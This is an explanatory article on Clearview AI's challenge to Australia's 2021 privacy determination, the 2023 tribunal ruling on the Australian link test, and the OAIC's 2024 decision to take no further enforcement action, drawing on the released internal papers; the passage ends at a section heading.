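# Clearview AI's challenge to Australia's 2021 privacy determination, and the regulator's 2024 decision to take no further action

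## What was Clearview ordered to do in 2021, and what did it challenge?

Clearview AI is an American company that sells facial recognition software to police forces and other government agencies. The software searches a large database of photographs that the company copied from public websites without asking the people in them. On 14 October 2021, Australia's privacy regulator found that Clearview had breached the federal Privacy Act 1988 and ordered it to stop collecting images of people in Australia and to delete those it already had. Clearview argued that Australian law did not apply to it and asked a tribunal to decide the matter again. In May 2023, the tribunal found that the law did apply and that Clearview had breached it. Clearview withdrew from the case before the tribunal made final orders. In August 2024, the regulator announced that it would take no further action, although the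 2021 order still stood and Clearview had not shown that it had complied.

### From web page to police search

Clearview uses a web crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies material from them. Kneller and Pace (2021), in *How to infringe the Privacy rights of millions of Australians*, describe the rest of the process. The crawler collects pictures of faces from social media and other sources, along with the page's address and the image's title, and Clearview stores all of it on its own servers. A machine-learning algorithm then converts each face into a vector, a numerical description of its features, which the regulator calls a biometric template. Clearview makes a template for every face it collects, whether or not any police force ever looks for that person.

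A search starts when a police officer uploads a photograph, perhaps of a suspect or a victim. The software makes a template of that face too and compares it with the stored templates. If two are similar enough, the officer sees a thumbnail of the stored picture and a link to the page it came from. The software only matches pictures, so an officer who wants a name will usually have to follow the link.

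The legal documents call the photographs from the web "scraped images" and the officer's photograph a "probe image". *A tale of two OAIC investigations* (Bloch, Hall and Brown, 2021) explains both terms. In 2021 the database held more than three billion scraped images. By early 2024 the company put the figure at 40 billion, according to the Australian news site Crikey.

### The police trials

Clearview entered Australia by offering police free trials of its tool between October 2019 and March 2020. iTnews' *Cop-used Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy, investigation finds* names the Australian Federal Police, Victoria Police, the Queensland Police Service and South Australia Police as the forces that accepted. Sadler reported in *Privacy watchdog finds Clearview AI breached the privacy of Australians* that officers tested the tool on pictures of themselves, suspects and victims, some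 of them children. Clearview sent messages encouraging officers to run unlimited searches and sign up for paid accounts, but none of the forces became a customer.

Clearview told the regulator that it had closed all its Australian trial accounts by the end of March 2020 and now refused any request for an account from Australia. The regulator found no evidence of new Australian users after that month. Closing the accounts ended the sales effort but did not stop the crawler from collecting images.

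The regulator separately pursued the police over their own obligations. According to the OAIC's *AFP ordered to strengthen privacy governance* (2021), the Australian Federal Police broke a government privacy code by using the tool without first completing a privacy impact assessment.

### The regulator and its powers

The regulator is the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which deals with both privacy and freedom of information. Angelene Falk was Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner in 2021. The Privacy Act applies to most federal agencies, to organisations with annual turnover above A$3 million, and to smaller ones that trade in personal information. These bodies must follow the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs) in Schedule 1 of the Act.

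The Commissioner used her power to investigate without a complaint. Her office began making inquiries in January 2020, the month *The New York Times* published a long exposé of the company, and opened a formal investigation in March. The UK Information Commissioner's Office joined it in July. The two regulators gathered evidence together under an existing cooperation agreement, but each applied its own country's law and reached its own outcome (OAIC, 2021).

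An investigation of this kind can end in a determination, the Commissioner's formal finding under section 52 of the Act. A determination may contain declarations, which tell the organisation what to do or stop doing. Under section 55 of the *Privacy Act 1988* (AustLII, 1988), an organisation must not repeat or continue the conduct that a declaration covers, and must take any steps it specifies within the period it sets. If the organisation ignores a declaration, the Commissioner cannot enforce it herself and has to ask a federal court for an order under section 55A.

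The Commissioner also could not impose a fine by determination in 2021. The OAIC's *Guide to privacy regulatory action* (2020) lists determinations and civil penalties as separate powers. To get a penalty, she had to apply to a court and show a "serious or repeated" interference with privacy. Sadler reported that the Commissioner had not applied for one against Clearview. A bill the government published a week before the findings came out proposed larger penalties, but a court would still have had to impose them.

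### The five breaches

The OAIC (2021) published its findings on 3 November 2021, almost three weeks after the determination. Falk had found breaches of five principles.

The most important was APP 3.3, which requires consent for the collection of sensitive information, including biometric templates. Clearview had not asked for consent, and Falk did not accept that people give it by posting a photograph where strangers can see it. Uploading an image, she wrote, "does not unambiguously indicate agreement" to its collection by an unknown company for commercial purposes, and many social media companies prohibit scraping in their published policies. People also upload photographs of other people. Clearview could not infer consent from someone's failure to opt out either, because few people could have known about the collection.

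APP 3.5 requires organisations to collect personal information by fair means. Falk considered the collection covert and indiscriminate, and weighed its potential harm against any public benefit. Her concerns included misidentification, identity theft and the exposure of children and victims of crime to searches. People cannot replace their faces as they could a stolen licence. Only a fraction of the people in the database would ever be connected with a police investigation, and Falk concluded that the intrusion on everyone else was neither necessary nor proportionate.

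The remaining three findings were that Clearview had not taken reasonable steps to notify people of the collection (APP 5), had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the information it disclosed to its users was accurate (APP 10.2), and had not put in place practices and systems to comply with the principles (APP 1.2).

Clearview answered few of these points directly. It argued that the information it handled was not personal information, which Falk rejected. Most of the dispute, then and later, was about jurisdiction. Clearview's main defence was that the Act did not apply to it, so, as Bloch and colleagues note, it did not specifically defend itself against a number of the alleged breaches.

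### The declarations

Kneller and Pace give the terms of the order. Clearview had to:

- cease collecting images and templates for its platform from individuals in Australia;
- destroy the scraped images, probe images, templates and other relevant information that it had collected from individuals in Australia in breach of the Act;
- confirm to the Commissioner, within 90 days, that the collection had stopped and that it had destroyed the data.

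Sadler applies the 90-day deadline to the destruction itself. The difference has little practical effect, since Clearview could not truthfully confirm a deletion before carrying it out. The period ended on 12 January 2022, counting from the date of the determination.

According to Bright Law's *When is a foreign company subject to Australian privacy law?*, the Commissioner's findings covered five kinds of data: images scraped from the web, probe images, the templates made from each, and "opt-out vectors". The opt-out vectors were also templates, which Clearview made from photographs that Australians had to send in when they asked to be left out of its search results.

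The words "individuals in Australia" made the order hard to comply with, because Clearview kept no record of where the people in its pictures were. On 19 August 2020, more than a year before the determination, its Australian lawyer, Mark Love, told the OAIC in a letter that the company was "unable to determine the location or nationality" of the individuals depicted. Crikey later reported this from documents it had obtained under freedom of information law. Without location records, a company can comply only by relying on indirect signs, such as a website's address or a server's location, or by deleting much more than the order covers. Falk concluded that because Clearview had collected billions of faces without checking where anyone was, it must have collected Australian ones.

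### Why "appeal" is a loose word

Clearview applied to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) on 3 November 2021 (OAIC, 2024), the same day the regulator published its findings. Press reports and law firms called the application an appeal, a term suggested by the tribunal's name.

The AAT, which reviewed federal government decisions until a new body replaced it in 2024, conducted a merits review, meaning it decided the whole matter afresh on the evidence before it. It could affirm the Commissioner's decision, vary it, or set it aside and substitute its own. By contrast, a court hearing an appeal on a point of law, or conducting judicial review, checks the decision for legal error and generally does not reconsider the facts.

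Clearview therefore did not have to show that Falk had made a mistake. But finding a flaw in her reasons would not be enough to win, because the tribunal could reach the same result for different reasons. The tribunal could also consider later events. Parliament amended the Act in December 2022, while the case was pending, and the tribunal considered Clearview's position under both the old and new wording. The tribunal would also have had to decide for itself what declarations to make, a question it left to a separate hearing, according to Lander & Rogers' *Case study*.

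### Clearview's grounds

According to *The decision is clear* (Kneller, Lynch and Pace, 2023), Clearview made two arguments. The first was that it had no "Australian link", so the Act did not govern what it did abroad. The second was that, if the Act did apply, Clearview was exempt from the principles because it was a small business operator.

Under section 5B of the Act, a foreign company in 2021 had an Australian link if it both carried on business in Australia and collected or held personal information there (Smith, Bloch and colleagues, 2023, *Ever-expanding jurisdiction*). (An amendment in December 2022 removed the second requirement.) Falk found that Clearview met both requirements. She relied on the police trials, which she regarded as commercial because they were meant to win paying customers, and on the automated, repeated collection of images of Australians' faces for profit.

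Clearview could counter that little of its business took place in Australia. It had no office there and had never earned revenue there. The police trials had produced no sale, and since March 2020 it had refused all account requests from Australia.

Clearview's second argument to the tribunal was that its crawlers ran from New York and fetched images from servers in North America. This could be true even of Australian photographs, because large platforms keep copies of the same material in many countries. A photograph taken in Australia and uploaded to a server there will probably also be stored elsewhere, as Crikey explained, and a crawler may never touch the Australian copy. If the relevant act is the transfer of a file from one computer to another, much of the copying of Australian material happens entirely outside Australia.

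The company had also argued during the investigation that the images were public. It said that anything on the open web that needed no password and could be downloaded in the United States was published and collected there, and that downloading it "cannot be considered as carrying on business in Australia". When the findings came out, ITPro's *Clearview AI ordered to cease data scraping in Australia* quoted Hoan Ton-That, then chief executive, as saying, "We only collect public data from the open internet."

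The narrow version of Clearview's argument is about place, and it deserved an answer on those terms. Ton-That's version implies that anyone may take public images, which does not address the finding under APP 3.3. That principle requires consent to the collection of sensitive information, and making a photograph visible is not consent to a biometric template. In a passage quoted by the Shepparton News, Damien O'Donovan, the senior member who decided the case, later observed that there was "no suggestion" that the people in the images had consented.

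The small business ground was the weaker of the two. Clearview had told the OAIC that its annual turnover was below $3 million but gave no evidence. Even if the figure was correct, the Act might still have applied, because it also covers small businesses that trade in personal information. The tribunal rejected this ground, and the outcome depended on whether Clearview had an Australian link.

### Timeline

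| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | The OAIC began inquiries into Clearview. |
| March 2020 | The OAIC opened a formal investigation. Clearview closed its Australian trial accounts by the end of the month. |
| July 2020 | The UK regulator joined the investigation. |
| 14 October 2021 | The Commissioner made the determination against Clearview. |
| 3 November 2021 | The OAIC published its findings, and Clearview applied to the AAT. |
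| 16 December 2021 | The OAIC announced its finding against the Australian Federal Police. |
| December 2022 | Parliament's amendment to the Australian link test took effect. |
| 8 May 2023 | The AAT held that the Act applied to Clearview and that the company had breached APPs 3.3 and 1.2. |
| 8 August 2023 | Clearview withdrew from the AAT. Some trade press wrongly gives August 2024. |
| 21 August 2024 | The OAIC announced that it would take no further action. |

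## Why did the tribunal find that Australian privacy law applied?

The tribunal held that the Privacy Act applied to Clearview because its web crawler repeatedly copied images from servers in Australia, and its business depended on copying images. Senior Member Damien O'Donovan gave the decision, *Clearview AI Inc and Australian Information Commissioner* (AATA 1069 of 2023), on 8 May 2023. He also found that Clearview had breached the Act, but left the orders to a further hearing, as the OAIC later told a Senate committee.

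### Two versions of the test

The Australian link test in section 5B changed on 13 December 2022, while the case was pending. The old version required a foreign company both to carry on business in Australia and to collect or hold personal information there. The new version drops the requirement about personal information. Most of the argument was about whether Clearview carried on business in Australia, which both versions require.

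The requirement that Parliament had removed did little to help Clearview. As Smith and colleagues explain, the tribunal treated information as collected in Australia when a server there sent it to a server abroad, and Clearview's crawler obtained images this way. The company therefore had an Australian link under either version of the law. Bright Law notes that O'Donovan found the link had existed since at least February 2020.

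### What counts as carrying on business

The tribunal asked whether a foreign company with no business facilities in Australia performs "repetitive acts" in the country that form part of, or assist, the transactions behind its business. The acts do not have to be commercial in themselves, and a person does not have to perform them, so automated requests from a crawler can qualify.

O'Donovan divided Clearview's business into three parts: collecting images and their attached data, developing software to search them, and finding police clients who would pay licence fees. Almost all of this happened in the United States. The only activity in Australia was servers there receiving and answering the crawler's requests. But the business depended on the images. "Without the harvesting there is no Image Library," he wrote, as quoted by Bright Law. Each copying of an image was therefore a transaction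 that supported the business, and some of those transactions took place in Australia.

O'Donovan limited this reasoning to collection that forms part of a business, as Clearview's did, because collecting data does not by itself amount to carrying on business. But the Australian images did not have to be important to the business. Clearview could presumably have run the same service without them, but he considered that irrelevant because harvesting images in general was essential to the company and some of the harvesting happened in Australia.

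Falk had reached the same result in 2021 partly by relying on the free police trials. Clearview could have objected to a link based on the trials because they ended in March 2020. The tribunal held that repeated collection from Australian servers was enough on its own, so Clearview's link to Australia lasted as long as its crawler kept visiting those servers.

Courts had said little about how the Act applies abroad, as Lander & Rogers point out, so the decision mattered more than most tribunal rulings. But it does not bind courts, which could interpret the Act differently.

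### One photograph, four routes

Suppose Clearview obtains a copy of a Melbourne woman's portrait. How the copy reaches Clearview determines whether obtaining it counts towards carrying on business in Australia.

In the first case, her running club puts the portrait on a website hosted in Sydney. Clearview's crawler requests the image, and the Sydney server sends it. This counts because one side of the exchange is physically in Australia. A steady flow of such requests is repetitive, though a single one would not be.

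In the second case, she uploads the portrait to a global social network, and the crawler copies it from one of the network's servers in the United States. This does not count, although the OAIC argued that it should. Her upload from Melbourne was an earlier transaction between her and the network, and she has no part in the crawler's later copying. O'Donovan reasoned that when one foreign server takes an image from another, nobody can know whether the image has any geographical connection with Australia.

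In the third case, her employer publishes the portrait on a site with a ".au" address and a server in Singapore. This does not count either, because both computers are outside Australia, even though the address suggests an Australian connection.

In the fourth case, she sends the portrait to the company herself from Melbourne. This would count wherever the company's server is, because a person taking part in the transaction is in Australia. The photographs that Australians sent to Clearview to opt out of its search results appear to fit this description, as do the pictures that Australian police uploaded during the trials. The tribunal's finding did not depend on either set of images.

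O'Donovan agreed with Clearview that copying a file from one foreign server to another was not business in Australia. Clearview still lost because its crawler also visited servers in Australia.

### What the 2022 amendment changed

Under the old version of section 5B, the Act would not have covered the portraits copied from the United States and Singapore, because Clearview had neither collected nor held them in Australia. O'Donovan indicated that under the amended version, once a company has an Australian link, the Act governs its handling of all personal information, wherever it obtained it. Copying the overseas portraits cannot create that link, but if Clearview's crawler regularly copies images from servers in Sydney, the Act covers the overseas portraits too.

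The Act also covers Clearview's handling of photographs of people with no connection to Australia. For example, it applies if Clearview copies a photograph of a man in Lyon from a French server and shows it to police in Ohio.

Smith and colleagues describe this as a generally acknowledged accident. The amendment was meant to cover foreign companies that do business in Australia but receive personal information from elsewhere, such as another company in the same group. Under the old wording, such a company could argue that it had collected nothing in Australia. Parliament responded by deleting the second requirement, which was the only part of the test that tied the information itself to Australia. King & Wood Mallesons considered in its *Privacy in Law Annual Update 2023* (2023) that the change had "radically expanded" the Act's reach abroad.

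The tribunal's finding of breach was much narrower than this. Bright Law reports that the unlawful practice was collecting sensitive information without consent from servers located in Australia. The 2021 declarations concerned images of individuals in Australia, wherever the server was. Their wording would cover a portrait of a woman in Melbourne collected from an American server, even though the practice the tribunal identified would not include it. The further hearing would have had to address that mismatch.

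### The breaches the tribunal upheld

O'Donovan first rejected Clearview's claim to be a small business operator. Kneller and colleagues give two reasons: Clearview's turnover exceeded $3 million, and it disclosed personal information to police forces for a benefit. Either reason alone would have defeated the claim.

He then considered four principles and found breaches of two.

| Principle | Commissioner, 2021 | Tribunal, 2023 |
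|---|---|---|
| APP 3.3: consent for sensitive information | Breached | Breached |
| APP 1.2: practices and systems for compliance | Breached | Breached |
| APP 3.5: collection by fair means | Breached | Not breached |
| APP 5: notifying people of the collection | Breached | Not breached |
| APP 10.2: accuracy of disclosed information | Breached | Not upheld |

The tribunal found that Clearview breached APP 3.3 by collecting sensitive information without the consent of the people pictured. An ordinary picture of a face is not necessarily sensitive information under the Act. In the tribunal's view, biometric information becomes sensitive when an organisation acquires it and uses it for biometric identification, and Clearview collected faces for that purpose. The breach of APP 1.2 followed because the company had not taken reasonable steps to put in place practices to ensure compliance.

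A later case about Bunnings, a chain of hardware stores, suggests that this part of the reasoning has lasted. Clayton Utz's *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* describes a tribunal ruling of 4 February 2026 that also classed facial images, in this case from shop cameras, as sensitive biometric information. Bunnings had not obtained consent, but the tribunal found no breach of APP 3.3 because one of the Act's exceptions applied. In Clearview's case, Falk considered the exceptions for threats to life and public safety in 2021 and found that they did not apply, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making.

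The OAIC's most important loss was on unfair collection, where the tribunal disagreed with Falk. The headline of Practical Law's *AAT finds Clearview, AI Inc bound by Privacy Act* (2023) records that the company's data-scraping practices were "not considered unfair".

This does not contradict the finding on consent, since the Act treats consent and fair means as separate requirements. But it matters for other companies, because the consent rule in APP 3.3 covers only sensitive information, while the rule on fair means covers all personal information. The decision therefore helps the OAIC against companies that scrape photographs to recognise faces, but much less against those that scrape names, posts or photographs and never analyse the faces.

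### Is a server's location the right test?

O'Donovan said Clearview would have to stop taking images from servers in Australia to "move beyond the reach" of the Act, the Shepparton News reported. Clearview later claimed to have blocked those servers. Smith and colleagues suggest similar geographical restrictions for other foreign companies that do not want to be subject to the Act.

A company can collect pictures of Australians without using Australian servers. Large platforms store copies in many countries, so a crawler running from New York may receive an American copy of the Melbourne woman's portrait even if nobody was trying to get round Australian law. A company that blocked Australian servers would lose pictures stored only there, such as those on a local club's website, but it could still build templates of the many Australians who use the big social networks. The intrusion on these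 people would be the same, yet the company would no longer be subject to the Act if it had no other business in Australia.

The rule is still a reasonable reading of the statute. The Act requires a company to carry on business "in Australia", so the tribunal had to identify something that happened there. If copying an Australian's picture were enough wherever the server was, a company could become subject to the Act without any means of knowing it. A company can at least check and control the location of a server. But the rule gives people in Australia weak protection, because it depends on where a website stores its files, which most of those people neither know nor choose.

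In European law, by contrast, the location of the people matters more than that of the server. Article 3 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can cover a foreign company that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Disputes still arise, as in the UK, where Clearview obtained permission in December 2025 to take its case to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

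### Does the amended test reach too far?

Lawyers who advise companies have mostly complained instead that the Act reaches too far. Smith and colleagues argue that a global company with an Australian link must now follow the Act everywhere it operates, and that the equivalent laws of the EU, California and China do not go as far. Kneller and colleagues told the Attorney-General that the Act may have become too broad and should continue to require some connection with Australia.

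The example of the man in Lyon supports them. Australia has little interest in how an American company treats a Frenchman's photograph, and French law already protects him. The OAIC can avoid the worst results through restraint, as in 2021, when it confined its order to individuals in Australia. But companies have to comply with the Act as Parliament wrote it, and they cannot count on the regulator to overlook most of what the Act covers.

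Before O'Donovan gave his decision, the government's review of the Privacy Act, published on 16 February 2023, had suggested consulting on a narrower test that would also require the personal information to be connected with Australia. This would exclude the man in Lyon and could keep the Melbourne woman's portrait within the Act even if it came from an American server. But it would not close the gap in the server rule, because a company would still have to do business in Australia to be covered. A company that did none would remain outside the Act however many Australian faces it collected.

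The government responded to the review on 28 September 2023. Hawker Britton's *Privacy Act Review Report Governments Response* (2023) lists the consultation among the measures in that response. According to Constantine, Fiddian and Benson's *Australian privacy law reforms 01* (2023), the government agreed to 38 of the review's 116 proposals and agreed in principle to another 68. It wanted to talk further with organisations and fully analyse the impact of those 68 before making a final decision.

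Almost three years later, the proposal had made little visible progress. On 31 August 2026, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland released a draft bill for public comment, which Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia's Privacy Act reforms* calls the most substantive stage of the reforms. The six schedules of the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026) cover subjects from core definitions to data security, but none is devoted to the Australian link.

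The draft would, however, change the rule that Clearview broke. Organisations would no longer need consent to collect sensitive information from a "publicly available document". The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform*, the consultation paper issued with the draft, says these can include photographs and social media posts, even if seeing them requires an account. A company in Clearview's position could argue that the exception covers its templates because it makes them from public pictures.

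Such a company would still have to satisfy a new requirement that any collection, use or disclosure of personal information be "fair and reasonable in the circumstances". The relevant factors include what a reasonable person would expect, whether people have a genuine choice, and whether the risk of harm is proportionate to the benefits. If the exception applied, the OAIC could no longer rely on lack of consent, the ground on which it won in 2023. It would have to argue about fairness, the ground on which it lost. However, the new test is broader and covers the purpose of a collection as well as the means.

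## How did the case end without the order being enforced?

Clearview withdrew from the tribunal case on 8 August 2023, before Senior Member O'Donovan decided what the company had to do. That left the OAIC with Falk's 2021 determination, which only a court could enforce. The OAIC considered going to court but announced in August 2024 that it would take no further action. By then Clearview had not shown that it had complied.

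### The argument over final orders

After O'Donovan's ruling in May 2023, the two sides argued about what the final orders should contain. The Australian Government Solicitor (AGS), a government legal practice, acted for the OAIC. Crikey obtained the AGS's correspondence with Clearview's lawyer, Mark Love.

In June 2023 the AGS asked the tribunal to make Clearview confirm that it had deleted all images from Australian servers. It also wanted the company to delete images on servers elsewhere that showed signs of a connection with Australia, such as an Australian web domain, location data from Australia, or a social media account that appeared to belong to an Australian. The AGS based this wider demand on the 2022 amendment to the Australian link test.

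Clearview claimed that it could not tell where anyone was, but it could have met at least part of the wider demand without knowing this. It kept the web address of each picture, so it could have searched for addresses ending in ".au". Finding Australian social media accounts would have been harder. Love had told the OAIC in 2020 that Clearview collected only images and their addresses, so it would probably have had to revisit each page to check whose account it was.

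According to an AGS letter of July 2023, Clearview replied that it had paused collection worldwide in October 2022 and had gathered no new images since. It also said that it had blocked Australian servers by IP address since January 2023. IP addresses identify computers on the internet, and each country has its own ranges of them, so a company can set its crawler not to connect to addresses in the Australian ranges.

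Even on Clearview's account, the pause began nine months after the determination's deadline of 12 January 2022. The tribunal could suspend an order during a review, so the delay alone does not prove a breach. Clearview had not previously told the tribunal about the pause, although doing so might have helped its case. If the crawler was idle when the amendment took effect on 13 December 2022, and the block was in place before crawling resumed, Clearview copied nothing from Australian servers under the new wording. It could have argued that the wider version of the Act had never applied to it, but Crikey does not report that it made this argument.

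Clearview's evidence was a six-paragraph witness statement, which the AGS called "extremely brief". The witness gave no proof of the blocking and did not explain how the company had done it. The AGS said it would ask the tribunal to demand documents showing that the block worked. Love objected to what he took as a suggestion that his client was lying. "The matters stated are not complicated," he wrote, and he recommended IBM's and Wikipedia's explanations of IP blocking. He added that most of the material Clearview searched was outside Australia, as was the OAIC's own website.

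Love was right that IP blocking is a simple technique, but a tribunal cannot learn from Wikipedia whether or when Clearview switched the block on, or which addresses were on its list. The block also does not affect pictures already in the database or on servers abroad, where, as Love said, most of the material was.

The AGS asked again for an order requiring Clearview to prove it had stopped crawling Australian servers, and this time the company agreed. The tribunal only had to hold a hearing to confirm the orders.

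### The withdrawal

Clearview withdrew before that hearing. Its general counsel told Crikey that the company wanted to "focus its resources on other matters" and had not had business or users in Australia since 2020. The timing suggests the company wanted to avoid giving proof, but no published document establishes this. Saving money is also a plausible motive, as the company had dealt with more than 25 lawsuits since 2020, according to chief executive Hoan Ton-That.

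The withdrawal ended the review without a new decision, so the 2021 determination remained in force. Formally, this was arguably worse for Clearview than the tribunal's orders would have been. O'Donovan had upheld only two of the five breaches in the OAIC's *Clearview AI breached Australians’ privacy* (2021), and his finding was limited to Australian servers, while the 2021 declarations were not.

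In practice Clearview gained from withdrawing from the case, because the 2021 declarations required it to confirm that it had complied, while the order it had just agreed to would have required proof. The OAIC would have needed a court to enforce either one, but the tribunal's order might have given it documents to use as evidence.

### Was Clearview complying?

Two reports in early 2024 made this question more pressing. On 25 January, Crikey reported that foreign police had used Clearview's software on case material from the Australian Federal Police. The Australian force confirmed this, according to *Investigation finds Clearview AI still used by Australian police* (2024), a news summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That headline overstates the finding, since the foreign police did the analysis. Crikey's report had little bearing on the determination, which concerned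 Clearview's collection of images.

In the second report, on 8 February, Crikey wrote that Clearview had continued to collect millions of images of Australians' faces. Crikey relied on the 2023 correspondence and on Ton-That's January interview with MLex, a regulatory news service. Ton-That said his lawyers had told him that the orders did not apply to images from servers outside Australia. He also said the company could not find and remove every Australian: "there's no way for us to really know if someone's Australian or not."

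His examples were Australians living in New York or visiting Italy, and Americans living in Australia. These show how hard it is to sort the pictures, but the citizenship data he said he lacked would not have solved the problem. The determination protects people in Australia regardless of citizenship, so it covers an American living in Sydney but not an Australian living in New York.

Ton-That's remarks are good evidence that Clearview had not deleted all the pictures the determination was meant to cover, since the company could not identify them and did not claim to have deleted a larger group that included them. The remarks are weaker evidence that Clearview was still collecting such pictures. Crikey's "millions" is a reasonable inference from the number of Australians on social media, but nobody had counted. The database had grown enormously since 2021, but some of that growth could have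 come before the pause.

Clearview also had an arguable legal defence on deletion. The declaration on deletion required it to destroy data it had collected "in breach of the Act", and O'Donovan had found that the old version of the Act did not cover copying from foreign servers. The declaration to stop collecting images was not limited to collection in breach of the Act.

Carly Kind, who became Privacy Commissioner at the end of February 2024, answered questions about the case in the Senate on 29 May. *OAIC won't pursue Clearview AI further on privacy breach* reports her saying that whether Clearview had complied was "not easily answered" because the company had no presence in Australia and checking was "a technical matter". Senator David Shoebridge asked whether Clearview had at least claimed to comply, and how the OAIC would verify such a claim. Kind said she would answer later.

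The OAIC finalised its written answer on 3 July and did not directly address either question. It told the Senate that the determination was still in force, that Clearview therefore had to confirm its compliance, and that the Commissioner would be "considering next steps". The answer implies that Clearview had not yet sent the confirmation, which had been due in January 2022.

### What a court case would have cost

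The OAIC later released, under freedom of information law, more than 300 pages of internal papers covering June to August 2024. It blacked out the legal memorandum and the file note of an important meeting in July, so the lawyers' advice is known mainly from short summaries in emails.

On 3 April 2024, the commissioners had asked what it would cost to take section 55A proceedings to their conclusion, what further expert evidence they would need, and how long the case would take. The lawyers' paper went to the Strategic Regulatory Committee, where the commissioners discuss major cases, for its meeting on 25 June. Falk, who was still Information Commissioner, asked that day whether it answered those questions, and the OAIC's principal lawyer sent her a summary:

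| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Hearing that Clearview contested | A$550,000 |
| Uncontested hearing | A$210,000 |
| Preparing the statement of claim | 3 weeks |
| Preparing an application to serve documents abroad | 2 more weeks |
| Judgment, if Clearview took part | At least 1 to 2 years |

The money covered the AGS, barristers and most expert fees. The lawyer warned that serving documents abroad could take longer, because the same step had been contentious in the OAIC's case against Meta and had taken about two months.

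The OAIC had already paid A$20,000 for a report by CyberCX, a cybersecurity company, plus the cost of preparing its instructions. The commissioners had asked for estimates, so Kind was surprised that the legal team had obtained further expert evidence, apparently this report, and new advice from counsel. She asked Falk whether this was "a reasonable diversion from instructions" or a sign of a problem, but acknowledged that the lawyers might have needed the evidence for their analysis. The released papers do not include CyberCX's findings or counsel's advice on whether there were "reasonable grounds", presumably for bringing a case.

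Money was clearly a concern. While preparing for the meeting, staff suggested that a senior manager could speak about the cost of the case in a "reduced budgetary environment". Falk also wanted projected costs for all the remaining investigations the OAIC had started on its own initiative. The lawyers had doubts about the benefit as well as the cost, and on 6 August a senior investigations official referred to their views on "the lack of practical benefit in taking further action against Clearview".

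The lawyers probably thought this because they doubted that an Australian order would have any effect in the United States, though the papers do not fully explain their reasoning. The committee's papers included a recent judgment in which an Australian court had refused to extend an injunction against X Corp, partly because an American court was unlikely to enforce it. Kind later circulated an article about that case, describing it as "relevant to the Clearview discussion".

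### When did the OAIC decide to stop?

The papers differ on whether the decision was made in June or July. On 1 July, the principal lawyer asked colleagues to meet Kind about what to do next "in light of the decision not to progress enforcement in the courts", and linked the request to the June meeting. On 19 August, Kind reminded Elizabeth Tydd, another commissioner, of a July decision by the committee "not to pursue enforcement action".

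The emails in between suggest that the OAIC reached its decision gradually. After the June meeting, officials discussed sending Clearview a letter setting out the OAIC's expectations, and possibly publishing the letter. On 12 July, the investigations official reported that Kind had told the committee that week that closing the matter was the "most likely direction", but that she wanted to speak to Falk before reaching a firm view. Staff then agreed to postpone the Clearview item planned for the committee's 23 July meeting.

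The committee may have ruled out court action in June and moved towards closing the whole matter in July, or Kind may have misremembered the month. The OAIC did not release minutes that would show which is correct. The date matters because the OAIC finalised its Senate answer on 3 July, and the committee's July meeting was on 9 July. If the committee ruled out court action in July, it was still possible when the OAIC told senators that it would be considering next steps. If the committee ruled it out in June, as the email of 1 July indicates, the answer was still not false, because staff were discussing other options, but it did not indicate to senators that the OAIC had set aside its main means of enforcement.

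### The reasons the OAIC left out

Staff then had to explain the decision to the public. The investigations official suggested a statement giving the OAIC's reasons and warning Australian organisations against using Clearview. He asked the lawyers to set out "why we can't effectively proceed against Clearview".

The lawyers wanted to say less. A senior lawyer wrote on 6 August that naming Clearview would imply that it was doing business in Australia while the OAIC did nothing, and that staff did not want to draw media attention to this. The lawyers' draft of 9 August named the company but, for much the same reason, avoided explicitly warning against using it. They also left out what the OAIC had learned about the problem, because it "would only highlight our limitations in preventing scraping under the Privacy Act".

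Kind and the investigations official then worked on a longer draft, which was much franker about the difficulty of acting across borders. The reasons changed considerably before publication:

| Reason for stopping | Lawyers' draft, 9–12 August | Longer draft, 12–14 August | Published statement, 21 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of evidence | No evidence of a current breach | Insufficient evidence to justify further action | Not mentioned |
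| Limits of technology | Hard to tell whether Clearview still operated in Australia | Hard to protect Australians' information abroad | Not mentioned |
| Difficulty of acting across borders | Not mentioned | Included, with courts' reluctance to grant injunctions they cannot enforce | Not mentioned |
| Earlier investigations and a US class action | Not mentioned | Included | Included |

The longer draft also had Kind saying that new policies and laws might be needed to deal with such cases. Falk replied on 14 August that it was "better to keep this simple". She offered a shorter version that cited the proceedings against Clearview around the world and said the OAIC would focus on wider issues, including the training of generative AI models. Kind's revised statement of 19 August was longer than Falk's but also left out the reasons about evidence, technology and borders.

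In the OAIC's statement of 21 August, Kind said she had considered whether to "invest further resources" in scrutinising a company the OAIC had already investigated. She mentioned regulatory investigations in at least three jurisdictions and the American class action. "Considering all the relevant factors", she was not satisfied that further action was warranted "at this time".

These reasons are weaker than the ones she left out. An investigation in another country does not delete pictures of people in Australia, and the OAIC's own investigation had ended with an order that Clearview had not shown it had obeyed. The reasons she left out included the difficulty of enforcing an Australian order abroad, which could have helped Parliament decide whether the law needed changing. The only explicit explanation for the cuts in the released papers is Falk's preference for simplicity. The lawyers'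 earlier emails suggest that embarrassment may also have been a reason, though the lawyers were writing about their own draft. A regulator also has good reason not to announce that foreign companies can ignore its orders.

The lawyers' claim that there was "no evidence before me that Clearview is acting in breach" may have been accurate about current collection, which the OAIC could not easily observe. But the determination also required Clearview to confirm its compliance, and the OAIC had indicated in July that Clearview had not yet done so. Publishing the claim could have wrongly suggested that Clearview had fully complied.

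Kind also dismissed the reports of continued collection as "not based on new information", saying they referred to statements Clearview had made in the tribunal in 2023. Falk had noted on the draft that she had not checked this, and the investigations official had said he was not entirely confident the draft was accurate. The lawyers reviewed Kind's later version and raised no concerns. Kind's claim was only partly right. The OAIC already knew about the 2023 correspondence, but Ton-That gave his interview in January 2024, five months after Clearview left the tribunal.

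Kind ended the statement by repeating that the determination "still stands". The Guardian (2024) reported the next day that there was no indication of whether Clearview had complied, and that the company had not responded to a request for comment. The OAIC continued to prepare for questions about the case, with a separate entry for Clearview in its *Privacy Folder*, a later set of briefing notes.

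## Could the regulator have done more against a company based abroad?

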